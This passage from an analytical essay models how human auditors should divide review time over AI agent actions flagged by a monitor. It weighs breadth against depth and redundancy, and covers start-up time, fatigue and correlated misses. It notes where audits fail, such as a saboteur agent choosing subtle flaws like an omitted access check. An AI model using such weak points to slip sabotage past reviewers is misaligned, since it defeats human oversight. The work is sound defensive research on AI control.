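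Companies may also have to choose between review methods, such as skimming a summary or reading the full record. *Fast or Slow* (Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin, 2018) studies a searcher who can use a fast method or a slower one that is more likely to succeed. Someone looking for a bomb, for example, might choose between a dog and a metal detector. If the slow method finds at least as much per minute, the searcher never needs the fast one. Even when the fast method finds more per minute, the slow one is sometimes better, depending on the other places left to search. The searcher wants to find the object as soon as possible and has no fixed budget, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to audits. But it suggests that more catches per hour isn't enough reason to choose summaries.

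### Whether recall falls as the audits add up

Breadth also requires each reviewer to make more decisions, and the people who approved Claude Code's commands caught fewer dangerous ones later in a session. In the running example, the best plan covers 200 actions and catches 54.5%, while depth covers 100 and catches 51.9%. If the extra audits lowered recall by about 5% of its value, that advantage would be gone. When the scores are worthless, however, breadth could lose 45% of its recall before depth caught up.

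*Oversight Has a Capacity* includes a simulation with a much steeper decline. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then recall falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. When this reviewer gets all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. That share falls to 42% when the reviewer gets only 64% of the actions, even though nobody reviews the rest. How far this result applies in practice depends on whether real reviewers tire in the same way.

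Experts who work at their own pace seem not to miss more as a session goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the records of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not change noticeably as they read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, their call-back rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

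The confidence interval includes a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over those 200 cases. A drop that large would matter in the running example, but it is far smaller than the decline among Claude Code's testers. An earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small decline: they detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases. In colonoscopy, some studies found that doctors detect fewer growths as the day goes on, but the large *Endoscopist fatigue estimates and colonoscopic adenoma detection* found no link between detection and either the time of day or the number of earlier procedures.

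Auditors resemble these doctors more than they resemble Claude Code's testers. But the mammogram readers had a lot of practice, since England's screening programme requires them to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. They also chose when to take breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this control over their pace may explain why the readers did much better than wartime radar operators, whose detection rates dropped after 30 to 45 minutes.

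### Remedies for tired reviewers

Shorter shifts are the traditional remedy, and European rules limit how long airport screeners can look at images without a break. The evidence for such limits is weaker than their wide use suggests. In one airport study, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they wanted them, caught as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute shifts. The study included only 22 screeners, so it could have missed a modest difference. The screeners' performance did decline over time when bags arrived quickly. This suggests that companies running audits should worry less about shift length than about rushing reviewers.

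Rotation gives reviewers a rest from auditing, so studies of breaks offer indirect evidence about it. Most laboratory studies find that breaks help. In the English data, however, experts called back more healthy women just after a break, without detecting noticeably more cancers. Another option is to change the order of the cases so that the same ones don't always come last. In a randomised trial, having the two experts who read each batch work through it in opposite directions did not raise the number of cancers detected.

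Telling people that detection falls during the day doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it either. NEJM Clinician describes a Californian hospital that put up posters about the decline in its colonoscopy rooms, but detection still fell by about as much afterwards.

Planted tests have better support, at least for attacks like the planted ones. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting targets raised detection of the letter planted more often from 70.5% to 78.9%. Planting helped even without feedback, apparently because the letter no longer seemed rare. An eye-tracking experiment suggests why the benefit is narrow. People looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had been seeing most, but didn't examine more of the display.

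Auditing ten planted attacks a week would take an hour at six minutes each. Shortening every audit slightly to free that hour would lower the breadth plan's recall from 39.3% to 38.6%, so planting attacks would have to raise recall by a relative 2% to make up the loss. The gain for the often-planted letter was about 12%. If auditors responded in the same way, planting would be worth the time even if only a fifth of real attacks resembled the planted ones.

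## The case for long reviews of fewer actions

Some attacks are hard to spot in the first minutes of an audit, but the case for short reviews depends on those minutes being the most productive. Suppose an agent changes one line in a file that controls who can access a system. The line looks routine until the reviewer learns what the agent's task was and realises that it didn't call for the change. For such attacks, the recall curve stays flat for some minutes before it rises, and a reviewer who stops before then has wasted the time.

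The proof that splitting time evenly catches the most attacks assumes a concave curve, so it also fails when the curve starts flat. If the first three minutes of an audit add nothing and the fourth adds something, two half-length audits can catch fewer attacks than one full-length audit.

### What start-up time does to the three plans

In the running example, depth's 100 audits of 24 minutes catch 51.9% of attacks. Now suppose that every audit begins with s minutes in which the reviewer can't find anything. Recall is zero until then, and afterwards

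r(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − s)/12)

If each review needs three minutes of start-up time, breadth loses 1,200 of its 2,400 minutes, while depth loses only 300. Redundancy also loses 1,200, because both reviewers have to work out what the agent was doing.

| Start-up time per review | Breadth | Redundancy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| 1 minute | 34.1% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| 3 minutes | 22.1% | 31.5% | 49.6% |
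| 5 minutes | 8.0% | 12.3% | 47.7% |

(The redundancy figures assume that the two reviewers' misses are independent, which flatters that plan.)

With no start-up time, the best plan for one reviewer per action spreads the hours over the top 200 actions and catches 54.5% of attacks. Once start-up time reaches about 1.7 minutes, longer reviews of fewer actions catch as many attacks as that plan. At three minutes, the 200-action plan catches 47.3%, and no division of the hours does noticeably better than longer reviews of fewer actions.

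Start-up time also makes depth less dependent on the monitor. With no start-up time, the monitor must rank the attack in the top 100 at least 45% of the time for depth to match breadth. With three minutes of start-up time, 27% is enough, and random scores would put it there 25% of the time. However, an attack that looks innocent to a hurried reviewer may also get a low suspicion score from the monitor, which could leave it too far down the queue to be reviewed under depth.

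If the scores are worthless, the best audit length is the one with the highest recall per minute. On this curve, that is 5.6 minutes when start-up takes one minute, 10.6 when it takes three and 16.3 when it takes six. So with three minutes of start-up time, reviewers should leave some actions unread even if they know nothing about where the attack is. About 227 audits of 10.6 minutes catch 26.6% of attacks, while 400 audits of six minutes catch 22.1%.

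Breadth would do better if reviewers didn't have to spend the start-up time on every action. If four flagged actions come from the same agent session, one reviewer can learn the context once and then judge all four. Grouping the whole queue this way would raise breadth from 22.1% to 35.4%. That large gain seems worth having under any plan, but depth would still be ahead.

Average recall can hide the effect of start-up time. Suppose reviewers need no start-up time to catch half the attacks (the obvious ones) and ten minutes to start catching the other half (the subtle ones). Many short reviews catch 39.3% of the obvious attacks and none of the subtle ones, while fewer long reviews catch 51.9% and 41.3%. A company that tests its reviewers only with obvious attacks would see recall rise steeply early in the review and conclude that short reviews work well.

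### How long reviewers take to understand what they are reading

The closest evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before they become part of a project. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), researchers watched ten reviewers, most of them very experienced, carry out 25 real reviews. In 23 of them, the reviewer first built up context, for example by reading the description of the change and the earlier discussion. Reviewers skipped this step entirely only when they already knew the context.

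Some reviewers also took shortcuts when a change was very large. They settled for a superficial understanding and relied on outside signs, such as whether the automated tests passed. A reviewer with six minutes to audit a complicated action might do the same. The audit would then be a different and worse kind of check than a 24-minute one, as well as a shorter one.

*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much of a review goes on orientation, which means choosing a change to review and learning its context and why its author made it. A researcher sat beside ten developers at a software company as they thought aloud through 34 reviews, which averaged 19 minutes and ranged from one minute to 75. When the researchers divided the transcripts into segments, 27% concerned orientation.

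If all segments took equally long, orientation would account for about five minutes of an average review. The figure for audits could be lower, because auditors with a ready-made queue wouldn't need to choose a task and thinking aloud slows people down. It could also be higher, because code reviewers can usually trust the author's explanation of a change's purpose, while auditors can't safely trust the agent they are checking. The worked example uses three minutes, which seems reasonable but is a guess.

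All 13 reviews that took six minutes or less ended in approval. All but one of the reviews that ended without approval took at least 20 minutes. This suggests that objecting to a change usually takes longer than six minutes. The short reviews didn't necessarily miss anything, since small and simple changes are quick to read and seldom have much wrong with them.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) provides better evidence that context matters. It compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that let one through. The results varied widely by type of flaw.

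| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, and mostly missed those they could recognise only by running the code or understanding more of the program. The researchers collected the caught and missed flaws in different ways, so the proportions aren't estimates of recall, and the data excludes flaws that nobody has found. Neither problem seems likely to explain differences this large.

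Two other results fit the same explanation. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change affected more directories, and more likely to catch it when they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews. An AI company could shorten the start-up period by having each reviewer follow the same agents or projects for a long time.

These flaws were honest mistakes, but a saboteur could choose which type to introduce. An agent that wants to leave a vulnerability in a system has little reason to use a notoriously dangerous function when leaving out an access check would also work.

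### Whether more time finds more

Reviewers in the Chromium OS data caught more flaws in longer reviews, but this is not direct evidence that more reading time helps. The researchers measured the time from the start of a review until the project accepted or abandoned the change, including the hours when nobody was reading. Finding a flaw may also make a review longer, because the reviewer asks for a correction and the correction takes time.

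*A Developer Does a Little Code Review* presents data on time spent reviewing, from work by Dunsmore published in 2000. For much of the first hour, reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate, about one every ten minutes. One plausible reason is that people read code at a steady pace and notice the defects on the page in front of them. Reviewers' ability to find more defects fell sharply after 60 to 90 minutes.

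If recall rises linearly with review time, depth is the better choice even when reviewers need no start-up time. If recall rose steadily to 86% at 24 minutes, it would be 21.6% at six minutes, and breadth would catch that share of attacks instead of 39.3%. Each extra minute on a suspicious action would add as much recall as the last, so reviewers should stay with the most suspicious actions until recall starts to rise more slowly. However, Dunsmore's reviewers were looking for several defects in the same code, so their results may not show how quickly a reviewer finds one well-disguised attack.

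Industry advice also favours going slowly. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading fewer than 500 lines of code an hour and about 200 lines per review. At 500 lines an hour, 50 lines take six minutes and 200 take 24. The advice is based on how many defects reviewers found per line, but nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers also slow down on code with many defects, which could make slow reviewing look more effective than it is.

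Reviewers given extra time may not spend it on the part of the record that needs it. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed a change that contained two bugs, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants found a bug more often when it came first than when it came last. Somebody who spends 24 minutes on an agent's session may similarly read the end less carefully than the opening. Starting the reviewer on the steps that the monitor found most suspicious would help, provided the monitor has picked the right ones.

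None of these studies measured recall minute by minute for a single hidden attack. A company could measure this by planting attacks in its queue and stopping reviewers after 6, 12 or 24 minutes, chosen at random. Random time limits would remove the main weakness of the code review data, which is that reviewers decided when to stop.

### When a slow search beats a fast one

Clarkson and colleagues model fast and slow searches for an object that lies in one of several places. The searcher knows the probability p that the object is in each place. A fast search of a place takes time t_f and finds the object, if it is there, with probability q_f. A slow search takes a longer time, t_s, but has a higher probability of finding it, q_s. Each search succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, and the searcher aims to minimize the average time to find the object.

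If each place allowed only one kind of search, the searcher would follow Blackwell's rule and always go where p × q / t is highest. With two kinds of search, the searcher also has to decide how to look. The theorem that the searcher never needs the fast search if the slow one finds at least as much per minute applies to any place where

q_s / t_s ≥ q_f / t_f

The proof starts with the case where the two rates are equal. The place can be pictured as a strip of ground that a slow search covers from end to end. A fast search is then equivalent to covering a random part of the strip. Several fast searches overlap, so the searcher goes over some ground twice before covering the rest once. Clarkson and colleagues compare both methods with an ideal searcher who can stop anywhere on the strip and later resume from the same point. Searching slowly every time takes p × t_s / 2 longer than the ideal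 on average, and any plan that includes fast searches takes at least as long.

Many short reviews of the same action would take no more time than one long review if reviewers could resume exactly where they left off, like this ideal searcher. Reviewers who have to work out the context again each time are more like someone searching the same ground twice.

In the running example, if the start-up time is more than about 3.2 minutes, a 24-minute audit has a higher recall per minute than a six-minute one, and the theorem rules out the six-minute audit. With a start-up time of exactly three minutes, the six-minute audit is slightly ahead, at 3.7 percentage points of recall per minute against 3.4, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is therefore the better choice. Four separate six-minute audits of an action have a combined recall of 63%, while one 24-minute audit has a recall of 83%. Over the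 top 100 actions, four short audits per action catch 37.9% of attacks, and one long audit per action catches 49.6%.

A small example in their framework shows why. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in either of two places. The first place can be given a fast search, which takes one minute, or a slow search, which takes 2.2 minutes. If the object is there, the fast search finds it 40% of the time and the slow search 80% of the time, so the fast search has a higher chance of success per minute. Searching the second place takes five minutes and always finds the object if it is there.

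A searcher who uses only fast searches in the first place should make two of them before trying the other place. The whole search then takes 5.65 minutes on average. Replacing the two fast searches with one slow search lowers the average to 5.45 minutes. The slow search takes slightly longer than the two fast ones, but it finds 80% of objects hidden there instead of 64%. The difference matters because a searcher who misses the object will next spend five minutes elsewhere. The rate per minute measures how quickly a search is likely to succeed, but not how much the searcher can rule out before moving on.

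For the fast search to be the right choice whatever the other places are like, it is enough that

q_f × (1 − q_s) / t_f ≥ q_s / t_s

The factor 1 − q_s is the chance that a slow search misses an object that is present. The condition means that even after a slow search has failed, a fast one would find at least as much per minute as the slow one did. It would then always be better to do the fast search first, and the searcher could put off the slow search forever. This condition is hard to meet. With three minutes of start-up time, the six-minute audit would have to find about 5.8 times as much per minute as the 24-minute audit, but it finds only 7% more.

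Between the two conditions, the best choice depends on the probabilities and on the other places. Clarkson and colleagues tested several simple rules on thousands of randomly generated problems. With eight places, all between the two conditions, always choosing the search that finds more per minute took about 2% longer on average than the best plan they could find. In the worst 1% of problems, it took about 7% longer or more. A better rule uses the fast search in a place when the object is very likely to be there, and otherwise allows either kind. It came within about 0.03% of the best plan in 99% of the problems.

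These differences are small, so choosing the length of an audit by catches per hour would often do little harm if reviewers could keep going until they found the attack. The harm is greater with a fixed budget, as the gap between 37.9% and 49.6% shows. The slow search also became more useful as the number of places grew. Among plans that used only one kind of search per place, the best ones chose the slow search in about 9% of these undecided places when there were two places, and in about 20% when there were eight. An audit queue has hundreds of places, but nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

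### A short look before the long audit

Reviewers could also give many actions a short first look and only the suspicious ones a long audit. Alpern and Lidbetter (2015), in *Optimal trade-off between speed and acuity when searching for a small object*, worked out when a quick pass should come first. In their model, a searcher looks for someone hiding on a line. A slow pass always succeeds, while a fast one succeeds with probability q. If the fast pass is four times as fast, the searcher should always start with it when q is at least 40%. When q is lower, the searcher should sometimes start with a slow pass.

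A six-minute audit is also four times as fast as a 24-minute one. Its recall is 39% with no start-up time but 22% with three minutes of it, so whether a first look is worthwhile depends heavily on start-up time. The comparison is loose, because auditors don't have to walk back along a line and even their slow audits can miss attacks.

Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, model the two stages directly. An auditor protects several targets and announces a plan, and the attacker then chooses which target to attack. In the first stage, the auditor investigates each target with probability x, looking for clues. An investigation turns up a clue with probability pᵃ if the target is under attack, and with a lower probability pᵘ if it is innocent. In the second stage, the auditor audits a target with probability y₁ after finding a clue and y₀ otherwise. The chance that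 an attacked target gets a full audit is

d = x × pᵃ × y₁ + (1 − x × pᵃ) × y₀

Liu and Shen prove that the auditor loses nothing by always auditing a target that shows a clue (y₁ = 1). Clues are more common on attacked targets than on innocent ones, so an audit that follows a clue is more likely to reach an attacked target than one that doesn't. If the auditor ignores some clues while auditing some targets without them, moving those audits to the targets with clues keeps the same coverage of attacks with fewer audits of innocent targets.

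Suppose the auditor investigates every target and finds clues on 80% of attacked targets and 20% of innocent ones. If the auditor then audits every target with clues and a tenth of the rest, the audits cover 82% of attacks (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) but only 28% of innocent targets. Auditing a random 28% of all targets would cover only 28% of attacks.

Liu and Shen ran their experiments on randomly generated games. One set had 50 targets, with a budget of 5 for full audits and 0.1 for first looks. A first look cost between a tenth and half as much as a full audit, and innocent targets produced clues between a tenth and half as often as attacked ones. The auditor gained a lot when first looks were cheap and accurate. In another set, the budget for full audits was 1 and the budget for first looks ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. At every accuracy they tried, an auditor without first looks would have had to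 increase spending by considerably more than the first looks cost to do equally well.

But in this model, a full audit never misses. If reviewers recognise only a fraction r of the attacks they audit, the chance of catching one is r × d. With a recall of 60%, the 82% in the example becomes 49%. First looks still help by the same proportion if recall stays the same, but Liu and Shen also give the two stages separate budgets. A team with one pool of hours has to shorten or drop long audits to make time for first looks.

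In the running example, a three-minute first look at all 400 actions would use half the budget and leave time for 50 audits of 24 minutes. Suppose one in eight harmless actions produces a clue, enough to fill the 50 audits. With no start-up time, the long audits have a recall of 86%. If reviewers find a clue on 60% of attacks in the first look, they catch 51.9% of attacks overall, the same as with depth. If they find one on 80%, they catch 69%.

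On the example's recall curve, a reviewer would recognise only 22% of attacks in three minutes. Finding a clue is easier than recognising an attack, so finding one in 60% of attacks is possible but far from assured. If reviewers need three minutes to understand an action, a first look of that length would have to rely on outward signs, such as a change to a file unrelated to the task. Attacks that need context to recognise are the most likely to lack such signs.

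An attack that passes the first look may never be reviewed again. If only 60% of attacks show clues at that stage, the other 40% never reach a long audit, however good those audits are. In the experiment with an AI auditor, the gate let some unsafe runs through this way.

Giving some of the long audits to actions without clues would recover very few missed attacks. If ten of the 50 long audits went to a random selection from the roughly 350 cleared actions, each cleared action would have about a 3% chance of a second look. The plan's overall catch rate would fall from 51.9% to about 42.5%, because ten actions with clues would go unaudited. Random checks are useful mainly for measuring how often the first look fails, and even that would take many more than ten.

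First looks work better when reviewers skip them for the most suspicious actions. In Liu and Shen's model, the auditor never needs to investigate the target that the attacker is expected to choose, and can decide right away whether to audit it. In the running example, reviewers could give the top 66 actions a 24-minute audit without a first look, take a three-minute look at the next 134, and fully audit the roughly 17 that produce clues. If the first look finds clues on 60% of attacks, this approach catches about 55% of attacks. That is better than the 51.9% from long audits alone, but barely better than the 54.5% that reviewers could reach without first looks by dividing their time according to the monitor's scores.

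## The case for several reviewers on the same action

A reviewer will miss some attacks no matter how long the review lasts, but a second reviewer might catch them. For example, someone who has never worked with database permissions may be no more likely to recognise a malicious change to them after 24 minutes than after six, while a colleague who has may notice it almost at once.

### What a second reviewer adds

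Suppose that k reviewers separately audit the same action, that each has recall r, and that their misses are independent. If the action is an attack, each reviewer misses it with probability 1 − r, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The chance that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of a reviewer who finds 70% of targets. Two such reviewers would find 91% and three would find 97.3%. Each extra reviewer adds less because fewer targets are left to find.

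In the running example, two six-minute reviews have a combined recall of 63.2%. The redundancy plan has 80% coverage, so it catches 50.6% of attacks.

However, one 12-minute review also has a recall of 63.2%. On the example's curve, a reviewer misses an attack after t minutes with probability exp(−t/12). The chance that k reviewers all miss it after t minutes each is exp(−t/12)ᵏ, or exp(−kt/12), which is also the chance that a single reviewer misses it in kt minutes. Recall would then depend only on the total review time, so using two reviewers would add complexity without catching more attacks.

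This curve assumes that every miss is due to chance and that a few more minutes of review might catch the attack. Suppose the reviewers also have blind spots, so that each has a 20% chance of being unable to recognise a given attack in any amount of time. The share of attacks caught then depends on whether they all have the same blind spots.

| Plan | No blind spots | Same blind spots | Different blind spots |
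|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 39.3% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Depth | 51.9% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Redundancy | 50.6% | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Best division of time, one reviewer per action | 54.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Same division, but two reviewers share each top-100 action | 54.5% | 43.6% | 46.4% |

"Different" here means that one reviewer's blind spots are independent of another's. Using several reviewers per action catches more attacks than one longer review once each reviewer is blind to more than about 11% of attacks. The plan in the last row does better still, because it uses second reviewers only where an attack is most likely. But start-up time removes most of the benefit. If each review needs three minutes of it, two 12-minute reviews of each top-100 action catch 40.0% of attacks, against 39.7% for a single 24-minute review.

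### When an attack is hard for everyone

Reviewers working separately can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to spot. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled a similar problem in software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions won't fail together, but an input that makes one version fail is often difficult enough to make another fail too. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended the idea to people looking for faults in a program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

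For audits, let θ be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular attack. Two similar reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all attacks, the chance that both miss is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The redundancy formula includes only the first term and omits the variance, which is zero only if every attack is equally hard. In practice, the formula therefore always overestimates the benefit of adding reviewers.

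The formula's error can be large. Suppose half the attacks are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Average recall is 50%, so the formula predicts that two reviewers will catch 75% of attacks and five will catch 96.9%. Two actually catch 59% and five catch 70.5%. Of the attacks the first reviewer misses, 90% are hard, so the second reviewer catches only 18% of them.

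Repeated clean audits are also weaker evidence that an action is safe when some attacks are harder to catch than others. If an action has a 10% chance of being an attack, five independent clean audits, each with 50% recall, would lower that chance to 0.3%. With these easy and hard attacks, it would still be 3.2%.

Variation in the difficulty of attacks does not favour depth over redundancy. If two short reviews are as good as one review of twice the length for every attack, they are also as good on average. The variation does make both plans less attractive relative to breadth, because the second half of the review time goes increasingly to attacks that are hard to recognise.

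### Two radiologists and the same mammogram

A breast screening trial in Oslo shows how far real readers fall short of the formula. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) covers 24,301 women, and four radiologists separately read each woman's images. Two used only ordinary mammograms, one of them with software that marks suspicious areas. The other two also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional technique that shows the breast in thin slices. Screening found cancer in 230 women.

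The two readers of ordinary mammograms found 146 and 152 of these cancers, and 175 between them. They would have found about 202 if their misses had been independent. The second reader found 84% of the cancers that the first found, but only 35% of those the first missed.

The true shortfall may be larger, because the total of 230 leaves out cancers that all four readers missed. Another 51 women were diagnosed with cancer within two years of a negative result, and all four readers had given 36 of them the lowest score. Many of those tumours were new or invisible at the time of screening, but experts who re-examined the images judged that readers using tomosynthesis should have caught 13 of the 51.

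The same gap in the data makes it hard to tell whether the tomosynthesis readers' misses were independent. One reader found 194 cancers and the other found 189. Together they found 227, slightly more than the 224 expected if their misses were independent. But nearly all of the 230 known cancers are ones that these two readers found, so their combined count was almost certain to be close to the total.

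The trial also allows a rough comparison between two quick readings and one slower reading. For healthy women, the median times for the two ordinary readings were 25 and 28 seconds, or 53 in total. The median times for the tomosynthesis readings were 62 and 58 seconds. A single tomosynthesis reading found 8% to 11% more cancers than two ordinary readings and took 9% to 17% more time, so both approaches found about the same number of cancers per minute of reading.

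Better images explain much of what the slower readings found. Of the 55 cancers that only the tomosynthesis readings caught, 28 were invisible or showed only vague signs on the ordinary mammograms. The trial therefore can't show that one long look at the same material is as good as two short ones. But it suggests that giving one reviewer more information, such as the full record of an agent's session, can be as useful as showing two reviewers the command alone.

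Even with tomosynthesis, only one of the two readers found the cancer in 71 cases, and the experts thought 69 of these cancers should have been detectable. Some misses seem to have come from haste. In 13 of 28 cases involving a star-shaped tumour or distorted tissue that only tomosynthesis had revealed, the reader who missed it spent less than the median reading time for a healthy woman. Another reader can easily catch what a hurried reader misses, although slowing down might work as well.

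Individual readers also varied widely. With tomosynthesis, one reader found 20 of the 34 known cancers in their cases, and another found 41 of 44. These numbers are small, but a company might gain more by identifying its best reviewers than by pairing average ones.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a much larger screening study that points the same way. Its 110 radiologists found 73% of cancers when reading alone. At that rate, two readers whose misses were independent would together find 93%, but double reading followed by a consensus discussion found 85%. Part of that shortfall may come from the discussion, where readers can talk each other out of a correct suspicion.

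### A person and a classifier

In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can work out how much a person adds to an automated check.

| | Classifier blocks it | Classifier allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approves it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human tester to the classifier raises the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

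This table shows what happens if either the monitor or the reviewer can stop a command. In an audit queue, however, reviewers see only what the monitor has flagged, so an attack is found only if both catch it. Here both caught 13.0% of attacks. In a queue, it helps if the reviewer catches the same attacks as the monitor, because a reviewer who excels at catching attacks the monitor never flags won't see them. To benefit from such a reviewer, a company would have to send some unflagged actions for review.

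### How reviewers come to share their misses

Showing the second reviewer what the first one decided is the easiest way to lose independence. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined the records of 1.1 million women in England, where some screening centres hide the first reader's decision and others don't. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden.

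When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second called back about 2.3% of women, whether or not they knew the first reader's verdict. That is mildly encouraging for audits, where a colleague's clean verdict might make the next reviewer less careful. The screening programme also found 82.4% of cancers with blinding and 82.6% without. However, this compared centres that already used different practices. First readers also called back fewer women where second readers worked blind, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

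Cooper and colleagues discuss a Dutch study in which women were called back if either reader was worried about them. The two readers found 83.1% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, but only 75.5% when they could.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader could look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs that agreed more didn't find noticeably fewer cancers, but with only 11 readers the study could easily have missed such an effect.

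People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In an earlier study by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other work. Those who had a partner and expected nobody to assess them individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and teams did better than individuals.

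In the running example, a drop of that size would remove most of redundancy's advantage. If each reviewer's recall fell by a quarter, redundancy would catch 40.2% of attacks instead of 50.6%, barely more than breadth.

People who share a task don't always loaf. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched for the letter E among Fs in blurry images designed to resemble mammograms, only 10% of which contained an E. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71%. The formula predicts 64% for two solo searchers, and the pairs did better because their members happened to find slightly more individually.

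These pairs spent almost twice as long on each image as the solo searchers, so the experiment can't show whether one person with twice the time would have done as well. The task also suits redundancy unusually well, because the targets were all the same letter and so probably varied less in difficulty than attacks do.

In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets kept appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They found fewer of the unmarked targets, 34% compared with 44%, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. They also raised far fewer false alarms.

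Auditors can take two precautions with little effort. They can hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided, and they can score each reviewer separately. A company that already plants attacks can use them for the scoring.

Hiding verdicts won't help if both reviewers rely on the same faulty information. If an AI model leaves the crucial command out of its summary of a session, everyone who reads only the summary will miss it. Shared training could do similar damage, and here the best measurements come from AI models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine such judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict less than one. The study estimates the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as k real ones as

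k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. However many similar judges somebody added, the figure could never pass 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Using models from different developers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), neither using different model families nor retraining the same model from a different random starting point gave consistent protection. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared six ways of replacing a single AI judge with a two-stage check. The gain was largest (10 percentage points) where the check's errors were least like the judge's, and smallest (3 points) where they were most alike. That is only six comparisons, but it suggests choosing a second reviewer by how their past errors differ from the first one's,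 rather than by job title or model name.

Software might still find some of what people miss. Jiang and colleagues tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had overlooked. The models detected 83% and 80% of these, slightly below their rates of 90% and 87% for the other cancers.

### Reviewers who search in different ways

Two reviewers can do better than the product of their average miss rates predicts if each is good at catching what the other finds difficult. When they use different methods, the average chance that both miss an attack is that product plus the covariance between their miss rates across attacks. The covariance is negative when attacks that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

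Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on programs for railway signalling. The researchers put 16 faults into two simulated programs, then trained some students to check the code by reading it and others to test how it behaved. The analysis included 27 checkers, who missed 43% of the faults on average, and 36 testers, who missed 48%.

| Who looks | Faults missed if misses were independent | Faults missed given how difficulty varied |
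|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Judged by average ability alone, two checkers look like the best pair, but the mixed pair missed the fewest faults. The two methods had very different weaknesses. Checkers found one fault 85% of the time and testers found it 6% of the time, while another fault escaped 81% of checkers and only 28% of testers. (The figures for pairs are calculations from individual results, since nobody worked in pairs.)

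Using two different methods once each can catch more attacks than using either one twice. Let a and b be the two methods' chances of missing the same attack. The average of (a − b)² across attacks is positive unless a = b for every attack, so the averages of a² and b² together exceed twice the average of ab. If using either method twice would miss the same share of attacks, then using each once misses fewer, even when the covariance of a and b is positive. If one method is much better than the other, using it twice may still be best.

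In an audit, one reviewer could read the agent's actions in order while another started from the changed files and checked what they now allow. An attacker would also find it harder to prepare for both methods. Nobody appears to have tested this on agent records, and the gain from mixing methods depends on the faults. In one of the two signalling programs, the mixed pair did much better than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently, and in the other it did slightly worse.

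### What to do when reviewers disagree

The redundancy formula assumes that the company acts if any reviewer objects. That rule catches the most attacks but also raises the most false alarms. The table assumes that reviewers make errors independently and that each reviewer objects to 5% of harmless actions.

| Rule | Recall if each reviewer has 39% | Recall if each has 60% | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
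| One reviewer | 39% | 60% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can object | 63% | 84% | 9.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 15% | 36% | 0.3% |
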